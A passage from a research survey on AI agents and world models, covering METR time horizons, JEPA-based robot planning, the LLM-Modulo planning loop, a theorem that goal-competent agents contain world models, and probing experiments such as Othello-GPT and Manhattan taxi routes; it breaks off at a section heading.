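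This is the best formal argument against relying on imitation, but we can learn little from it about how often language models delude themselves in practice, because Ortega and colleagues give only derivations and a toy simulation. They also say that the error becomes negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Lampinen's learners avoided the error because the record included their expert's experiments, and so contained the reasons for its later choices. The same is true for an agent that reads the error message before it names the bug. The argument counts against stopping after pretraining, and it supports the second step of the recipe that Patel defends.

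### How competent such agents have become

The best-known measure of what the recipe has achieved is the 50% time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

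In August 2025, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its results, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's updated results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On the original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months.

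This is strong evidence that the agents can work competently toward goals. The tasks set many different goals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and some take a skilled person many hours. An agent that only repeated familiar sequences would be unlikely to get through a long debugging task, where each repair exposes a new problem. But all these agents were pretrained, so the figures can't show how far an agent without pretraining would have got.

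Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth since GPT-5 has been above that range, so the correction matters more for earlier growth.

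Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. In January 2026 METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because the models saw poorly. Models are also weak at judgement. For the November update, Newsroom America reported, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the argument about starting rates, because a decent first attempt helps reinforcement learning only if there is a way to tell when an attempt has succeeded.

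None of these figures measures learning during use. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and the runs are independent, so nothing the agent discovers in one helps it in the next. Within a run it can learn a good deal in context, but the score doesn't separate what it learned from what it already knew. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, comes closer to separating the two. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and METR compares the agents with a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. Patel's new employee acquires that knowledge over months on the job. To measure this kind of learning in an agent, METR would have to set a long series of tasks in one project, let the agent keep its notes or update its weights, and see whether it did better on the later tasks than a fresh copy would.

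## The case for separate world models and planners

Sutton and Patel disagree about where an agent's knowledge should come from, while Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati object to how a language model chooses what to do. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants one network to predict the consequences of actions and a search procedure to choose which action to take. Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, would let a language model suggest plans as long as something else checks them. In both designs, the language model is at most one component of the agent.

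### What LeCun wants a network to predict

LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in its first three months, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered language models a dead end in July 2026. He gave his reasons in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

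A network can't predict exactly which word comes next in a text, but it can give every word a probability, because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. Much of what a frame shows, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, can't be predicted from the earlier frames. LeCun concludes that a network should predict a simplified description of the next frame that omits whatever is unpredictable. Scientists simplify in the same way when they use the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature without including the position and speed of every molecule.

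LeCun's other main argument is that an agent has to search to solve a new problem, generating possible solutions and testing them, whereas a pure language model just writes one token after another. Some systems produce many answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he calls "a very primitive form" of search. He thinks agents should search over abstract descriptions of the world rather than sentences.

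The first argument, about unpredictable detail, mainly concerns cameras and other sensors. LeCun says that such detail is not much of a problem in language, and he accepts that a system can check programs and proofs by running them. Most of the argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that types commands. The argument about search does, but before acting, current models can write out several options, follow each one up and abandon those that fail. LeCun would say that models shouldn't do this search in written text, but it works well enough for agents to complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

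### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input, and a JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one at Meta, with LeCun among them, on more than a million hours of internet video. Each training step goes like this:

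1. A program cuts a video clip $y$ into small blocks and hides some of them, which leaves a partial clip $x$.
2. A network called the encoder, $E$, turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor $P$, receives these embeddings and the positions $\Delta$ of the hidden blocks, and guesses the embeddings of the hidden blocks.
4. A slow-moving copy of the encoder, $\bar{E}$, reads the whole clip and supplies the embeddings that the predictor should have guessed.
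5. Training adjusts $E$ and $P$ to reduce the error on the hidden blocks,

$$\|P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\|_1$$

The encoder helps determine its own targets, so it can make them easier to predict by leaving out details that the predictor can't infer. The design is meant to allow this, but the encoder could also give every clip the same embedding, which would reduce the error to zero without the network learning anything. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it by never training $\bar{E}$ directly and instead setting its weights to a running average of the encoder's recent weights.

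So far the network predicts what is missing from a video without taking actions into account. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of people steering a robot arm. The video included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels. The predictor uses the current embedding, the gripper's position and an action to predict the next embedding, which makes the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model.

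### Planning by searching over actions

A person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into an embedding $z_g$ and the current camera image into $z$. With $s$ for the position of the gripper, the planner looks for the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\|P(a_1, \ldots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g\|_1$$

which is the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. It starts with random candidates, predicts where each would lead, keeps the best ones, and draws new candidates close to those. After several rounds the robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again. Nobody has to train it for a particular task, since a new photograph is a new goal.

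Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. With V-JEPA 2-AC, the arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a network that imitates recorded actions without planning, succeeded in 15% of trials or fewer on all four grasping and pick-and-place tasks. The team also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos needed four minutes of computing per action and never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC compared ten times as many candidates in 16 seconds. This is good evidence for LeCun's point about pixels, although the team had to adapt Cosmos to robot control and knew of no earlier attempt to do so.

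The experiments are weaker evidence about planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, people did the long-range planning by supplying two intermediate goal photographs, one showing the gripper holding the object and the other showing the object near its destination. The system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors add up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

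AMI's main answer in 2026 is a hierarchy. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026, again with LeCun) stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes an intermediate goal for the next level down. This repeats down to the lowest level, which chooses the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its destination in 18% of trials with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, but 63% with four.

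Part of the improvement came from how the higher levels represent the robot. Their embeddings omit the movements of its legs, which are too fast to predict far ahead, but retain its position in the maze. Distances between these embeddings increase smoothly along the corridors, so the planner can use them to measure whether the robot is getting closer to the goal. In the lowest level's embeddings, nearly every distant place is equally far from the goal. When Zhang and colleagues made all the levels share one kind of embedding, the three-level planner did only about half as well.

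An encoder can discard the wrong information, because what is easy to predict isn't always what matters. In robot videos with a different room in every episode, the encoder kept the room, which doesn't move, and discarded the robot arm. Planning then failed completely. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer the action taken between two successive embeddings. They compared the planned paths with those of human operators, but have not yet run the planner on a physical robot.

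Meta has tested a larger JEPA without intermediate photographs. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor with 8 billion weights on 6,692 hours of robot data. Given only a photograph of the final state, a real robot arm using this predictor to plan succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The figures for π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, were 5%, 0% and 53%. The planner therefore did worse on pick-and-place, the task that most needs planning, though Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the two systems received different training and different kinds of goals.

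All these systems learned from recordings, and their weights stayed fixed during use. LeCun wants agents to try actions whose outcomes they can't predict and then correct their models, but these experiments did not test that. They show that a separate world model can be useful, not whether an agent can build one from its own interaction.

The world model also may not need to be a separate network. One network can learn both to choose actions and to predict their results, and Zhu treats these as two ways of querying the same joint distribution over actions and observations. LeCun's case for a planner would still hold, because the network would need a way to compare actions.

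### Kambhampati's objection and the LLM-Modulo loop

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model can't guarantee its plans are correct. They distinguish general knowledge about planning from the ability to put together a plan that works. In the grid with the key and the lever, general knowledge includes the facts that keys open doors and levers move bolts, but a working plan must also account for the key being useless while the lever is down. Kambhampati and colleagues think language models are good at supplying the general knowledge but produce plans by approximate retrieval, recalling something that resembles plans in their training data. When they tested GPT-4, only about 12% of its plans ran without errors and reached the goal.

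Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model can't be working out the answer when it replies at once, because it does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. This is less persuasive for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, because it can write more for a harder problem. They reply in a footnote that step-by-step prompting changes the original question. They also tested older models than the ones companies now train to reason at length. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the planning abilities of language models as contested.

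Letting GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers to graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours, made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones. The group found that it was no better at checking solutions than at producing them.

They therefore propose a loop called LLM-Modulo:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
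2. Translators, which may also be language models, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt.
5. The model revises the plan, and the loop repeats until a plan passes or the budget runs out.

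A typical hard critic is VAL, a program that checks whether a plan obeys a domain's rules and achieves the goal. With VAL as critic, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of problems about transporting goods.

If the hard critics accept only correct plans, the loop returns only correct plans, no matter how bad the proposals are. Even a random generator would have the same guarantee. The model affects how often the loop returns anything. Suppose each proposal is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of finding a correct plan within $k$ rounds is

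$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

For $q = 0.12$ and $k = 15$ this is 85%. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model used the criticism, because repeated guessing could produce the same rate.

The guarantee also depends on the critic's rules. If the rules given to VAL leave out the bolt in the grid, it will approve "key, door, flag" and the door will stay shut. Kambhampati and colleagues expect human experts to settle the rules once for each domain, with a language model's help. *SokoBench* (2026) describes a variant for a box-pushing puzzle in which people wrote and verified the rules, the language model described the particular puzzle, and a conventional planner solved it. This arrangement is sensible when someone knows the rules, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to discover them, and the loop provides no method for doing so.

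### When the model writes the checker

A checking program behaves the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. A language model could write the rules of the grid as code, run each plan through it and discard the plans that fail. The check would then be outside the model in the sense that matters, because the model's opinion of its own plan would no longer decide whether the plan is kept. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves took a step towards this in a travel-planning experiment, where they found that language models could write working code for the hard critics and, with only light human supervision, list which critics were needed.

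A model that writes its own checker may make the same mistake in both the plan and the checker. If its plan wrongly relies on levers opening doors, the model will probably write that error into the checker, which will then approve the plan. The remedy is to compare the checker's predictions with what actually happens and rewrite the checker when they differ, as some agents do when they write the rules of an unfamiliar game as programs. This doesn't guarantee a correct checker, because code that reproduces a thousand observed moves can still be wrong about a lever that nobody has pulled, but a human expert new to the game would have no guarantee either. The approach therefore meets Kambhampati's demand for an outside check, except for the certainty that nobody could have about untested parts of the game.

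Another option is to use the checker during training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes rewarding a language model when VAL accepts its plans. This may make the model propose better plans, but after training, the plans aren't guaranteed to be valid unless something still checks them.

### Where the views make different predictions

Sutton, Patel, LeCun and Kambhampati haven't all put their disagreements as predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to at least five questions.

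1. Can a network trained on recorded data predict what an action will cause? Sutton's argument implies that a language model will fail where events differ from what people would say, so accurate predictions in such cases would count against him. LeCun's implies that models that predict pixels will control robots worse, or at greater cost, than models that predict embeddings. A video generator that did equally well at the same cost would count against that.
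2. Does a model still plan well if someone renames the objects and actions but leaves the problem the same? Kambhampati expects an unaided model to do much worse. A model that did equally well under both sets of names would be strong evidence against retrieval.
3. What helps an agent in an environment that nobody has described? Patel's argument implies that a pretrained agent will need far fewer attempts than one that starts from nothing, and LeCun's that adding a world model and a search procedure will reduce the number further. Each is wrong if the addition makes no difference.
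4. What can a model learn from its own attempts? Patel's argument implies that it can come to solve problems it almost never solved before. Kambhampati expects improvement only if something reliable outside the model checks the attempts, so a model that steadily improved at planning by trusting its own verdicts would refute him.
5. Can an existing pretrained network go on learning while people use it? Sutton's colleague Javed thinks that someone would have to train a new network from scratch with different algorithms. He is wrong if a current language model can update its weights on the job, do better on later tasks than a fresh copy, and keep its older skills.

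## What success at goals proves about an agent's world model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that, at least in simple environments, an agent that is competent at enough goals must have a model of the world. Their proof shows how to reconstruct the environment's transition function from the agent's choices alone. For such agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking and reacting can do without an internal one.

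### The setting

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The grid with the key and the lever meets these conditions if the agent can also drop the key and shut the door again. It no longer meets them if a different key starts to work after twenty episodes, because the transition probabilities then change.

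A sub-goal specifies which states or actions count as success and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may also offer a choice between several chains of sub-goals, in which case its depth is the length of the longest chain. The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and it is competent in the sense defined earlier, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$.

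### Reading probabilities from bets

Suppose the lever is stiff, so that a pull moves it up with probability 0.7. A questioner who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- step left, then pull the lever ten times, with the lever going up at most $k$ times
- step right, then pull the lever ten times, with the lever going up more than $k$ times

After each success, the agent pushes the lever down again. It can't influence how often the lever moves, so its first step is to choose the result it predicts is more likely.

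The questioner repeats the offer with $k$ rising from 0 to 10. A perfect agent steps right at first, because the lever will almost certainly move more than zero times. The chance of "at most $k$" is only 35% at $k=6$ but 62% at $k=7$, so the agent switches to stepping left at $k=7$. The questioner divides 7 by the ten pulls and gets 0.7. By making similar offers for every combination of state, action and next state, the questioner can recover the whole transition function.

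An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may take the worse bet only if that bet has at least half the chance of the better one. It can therefore step left as early as $k=6$ (35% against 65%), or still step right at $k=7$ (38% against 62%). At $k=5$ and $k=8$ the odds are about 85 to 15, so it must take the better bet. The switch thus comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

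Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for pulling the lever from the right state and one for the result. With the opening step, ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that for a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$,

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, a perfect agent and $n = 51$ (25 pulls), the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. Greater depth shrinks it, and a higher failure rate enlarges it:

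| Largest error for $P = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.75$ | $\delta = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 51$ | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| $n = 201$ | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| $n = 5{,}001$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Halving the error takes about four times the depth. (For nearly perfect agents the formula is too cautious, and the error shrinks faster than this.)

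If $P$ is 0 or 1, the error is zero. For example, the key never opens the door while the lever is down, and an agent with any failure rate below 1 never takes a bet it can't win, so its choices reveal exactly how the bolt works. But for an event that happens once in a hundred tries, even a perfect agent at depth 51 leaves a possible error of 0.02, which is twice the event's probability, so an agent can be competent at that depth and still ignore rare accidents.

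### Agents that look one step ahead

If the goal is only for the lever to be up at the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve this, but not how likely that action is to succeed. It will pull the lever whether a pull works 1% of the time or 99%.

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even if an agent chooses perfectly for every goal it must reach immediately, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't rule out any value. Such an agent might still have a world model, but its success isn't evidence of one.

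They also criticize the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. By the theorem's standard, a controller that does the same thing in every state can count as a model.

### Recovering models from imperfect agents

Real agents fail completely at some goals, and then the bound guarantees nothing. To test whether the bets still work, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action has at most five possible results. Their agents acted at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from that experience, and planned with those estimates. The questioning program received only the agents' choices, and it used a simpler bet that compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

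Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the method recovered good models. With bets of depth up to 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for agents with 10,000. Bets of depth up to 100 did almost as well (0.032), so the extra depth added little. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. Ten thousand steps allow about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

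This is good evidence that the method still works on uneven agents. But Richens and colleagues built an explicit model and a planner into every agent they tested, so it isn't evidence that a world model arises in an agent that wasn't designed to have one.

### Chance and hidden states

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and few agents can see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

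Randomness lets an agent hide its ignorance. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets wins half the time, and since nothing can win more often than always, its failure rate is never above 0.5. Its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta < 0.5$. For $m$ tries, which make a goal of depth $2m+1$, he proves

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

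For $P=0.5$ and 25 tries, this allows an error of 0.18 if the agent is perfect and 0.28 if $\delta = 0.4$. The original bound allows 0.10 and 0.13.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only observations, but still defines the goals in terms of the true states. An agent in complete darkness can choose the right first step and then act at random for as long as it takes, because it will eventually pull the lever ten times, perhaps without noticing that it has reached the goal. The agent therefore needs the knowledge required by the theorem only to choose its first step, not to find its way around. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking a long time. The result also fails if the goals are defined in terms of observations, since an agent to which every state looks the same can then succeed perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities.

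*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a more natural approach, in which the agent bets on its own future observations. Suppose the agent can't see the lever from the door and must bet on whether the key will work. If its memory is the same whichever way it left the lever, it will make the same bet in both cases and lose in one. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low *average* failure rate on such bets must remember the differences that matter, even if it acts partly at random. This shows that the agent has a memory and some ability to predict, but it doesn't reveal the probabilities the agent assigns, because a yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent treats the chance as above or below a half. Recovering those probabilities requires offering the agent a choice between the same bet and lotteries with known odds. Success at goals also can't show that an agent knows about things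 those goals never test, such as a lever it has never needed.

### How demanding the premise is

The requirement in the last column of the table is stricter than it looks. The agent needs only 1% of the best possible success rate, but it needs this on *every* goal up to the given depth, and small shortfalls multiply. If it achieves 99% of the best possible rate on one sub-goal, it falls below 1% on a goal that repeats this sub-goal 500 times. To stay above 1% over 5,001 repetitions, it would have to achieve about 99.9% of the best possible rate each time.

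Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *World Models in Pieces*. If an agent is not optimal and chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse. They conclude that seeking one guarantee for all goals is a mistake, and instead test single transitions, using goals whose best success rate depends only on the transition being tested. An agent that does well on those goals must encode that transition accurately in its choices.

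They tried this in a maze with 625 squares. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at transitions that had passed the test, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed. Such uneven performance is a more believable picture of a capable agent than a uniform failure rate. A practical drawback of the test is that whoever runs it must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it.

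In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, reach a similarly limited conclusion for agents that follow natural-language instructions. They prove that an agent that succeeds at a set of instructions must have a partial world model covering the actions that work in a given situation, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. They consider language models too inaccurate to serve as full world models in a search.

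### Holding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, the rule that turns goals and situations into actions, and not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could consist of an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. A questioner could find the value of $k$ at which the entries switch from right to left and work out that the lever moves 70% of the time. The table therefore contains a world model by the theorem's standard, even though the agent only looks up entries and the questioner does all the inferring.

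Zhu lists two uses for knowledge of the world besides planning. A model can generate simulated practice for training, or the knowledge can go into a policy that acts directly. Somebody could therefore use a model to fill in the table and then delete the model.

An agent that plans with a model and an agent that uses a table would adapt differently if the rules changed. Suppose someone rewires the bolt so that the key works only when the lever is down. The first agent has to correct its predictions about using the key, and all its plans then adjust, while the second has to correct every table entry that involves the door, one at a time. This difference matters a great deal for an agent that is supposed to learn by itself, but we can't use the theorem to determine which kind of agent we have. Researchers have to look for signs of planning inside the network or test how the agent copes with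 such a change.

Failure at goals does not prove that an agent lacks an accurate world model. The agent may have one but plan badly with it, so that its choices show less than it knows. Richens and colleagues accept that probing a network's internal activity might reveal knowledge that their questions miss.

The theorem also doesn't depend on where the policy came from. A programmer who knows the grid could write one by hand, and the bets would recover the bolt from it just as well. The result therefore can't settle whether agents should start from human text, as Patel thinks, or from experience, as Sutton does. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun wants, because a general agent has to learn one anyway. One could just as easily argue that designers have less need to add a model if competence brings one with it. Richens and colleagues also infer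 that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning on the job, which is close to what Sutton and Javed conclude from the size of the world.

These environments differ greatly from the ones where language models work. A coding agent sees only a few files of a large system, other people change the system in the meantime, and some of its actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be undone. Its success rate on useful software tasks is an average, so it doesn't limit the agent's failure rate on each goal of a given depth. Checking the premise directly would also take a lot of work. Even the environment with 20 states has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each of which needs its own series of bets, and an ordinary computer has vastly more states.

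## Tests for world models in networks trained on recorded data

The theorem on goals does not apply to a network that only predicts records, because such a network does not pursue goals. Researchers test these networks for world models directly, in settings small enough that the true state and rules are known. The easiest test checks whether the network predicts a legal next move. Harder tests check whether its internal activity encodes the state, whether it makes the same predictions after different histories that lead to the same state, whether it can use the state for a new task, and whether it can simulate the environment over many steps.

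### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiment is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a board game in which each new disc flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The network received each game as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its first choice of next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games don't explain this, because another network, whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves, chose an illegal move in only 0.02% of cases.

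The team then trained a probe, a small second network that takes Othello-GPT's internal activity and classifies each square as empty, black or white. It misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while a probe on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. But a probe may find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, where the network can't have memorised the right moves, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

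Later work strengthened the result. The 2022 probe had to be nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

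This is strong evidence for a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who ask only whether the present state can be read from the network. It is arguably also evidence that the network captures the effects of legal moves, because Othello-GPT receives only moves as input and has to compute which discs each move flips to represent the board correctly.

### Taxi routes and detours

Producing legal moves is, by itself, weak evidence that a network has a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows that continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

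Vafa and colleagues therefore compare histories. In their compression test, two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. In their distinction test, if two histories lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after one and not the other.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applied its tests for world models to networks trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each record gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and one on random walks. All three almost always named a legal turn, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new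 pairs of places.

The network did worse when it was forced to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced its turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there.

| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
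| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides contain at least one. The first network's success rate also fell by nearly a third, which suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to make it fail.

Even the network trained on random walks seemed to lack a proper map of Manhattan. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check that a few errors couldn't have caused this, they added random errors to true routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

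The amount of data does not seem to explain the random-walk network's advantage over the shortest-route network, though it trained on 91 million routes against 2.9 million. The network in the middle row of the table trained on 31 million routes and did no better than the one with 2.9 million, probably because its routes still showed only efficient driving. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, although there were also over a hundred times as many random games.

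In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas gave another explanation for the impossible map. They found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. They could also read where a move would lead for 89% of the legal moves they tested at intersections held out of the probe's training. When they edited the network's representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the correct turn from there.

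The network makes illegal turns when it loses track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for its true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. This happens mostly when the network has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

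When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's representation of its correct position after every move, success in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so either the repair was crude or something else also goes wrong. By contrast, the network trained on shortest routes with unaltered lengths seems never to have acquired a good map, since only 13% of its intersections were readable to the same standard. Vafa and colleagues' tests correctly detected unreliable predictions in both kinds of network, but couldn't distinguish a network with a bad map from one that has a good map but loses track of its position.

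### Good orbits, nonsensical gravity

A person who understands how something works can usually answer new questions about it after seeing a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests networks for this ability. The probe examines what a network learns from a small dataset to infer which situations the network treats as alike.

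For Othello the procedure is as follows. The researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled move sequences. They do this with 100 different sets of labels and record each copy's predictions for other sequences. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board that sequence $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. A network that generalises by board should make

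$$P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

high, because the labels depend only on the board. The same probability for two *different* boards should be no higher than chance.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did poorly. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the pretrained one scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, and telling those boards apart matters least for predicting a legal move. With enough further training, the networks could still use what they had learned about the board. When the researchers trained them to judge which colour had more discs, accuracy was 96% with pretraining and 75% without it.

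The orbit experiment is more striking. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates. On new systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

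and the researchers fine-tuned the network to output this force. They then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the outputs. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that was given the true masses and distances led the same program to Newton's law all five times.

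The network had a chance to learn the law even though a planet's mass can't be inferred from its orbit. The fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system, which fixed the effect of the masses and left only the distance to account for. The result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. It doesn't explain why this network failed to learn the law, but the most obvious possible causes were the data and the way the network processed them.

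### How Liu and colleagues got forces out of a transformer

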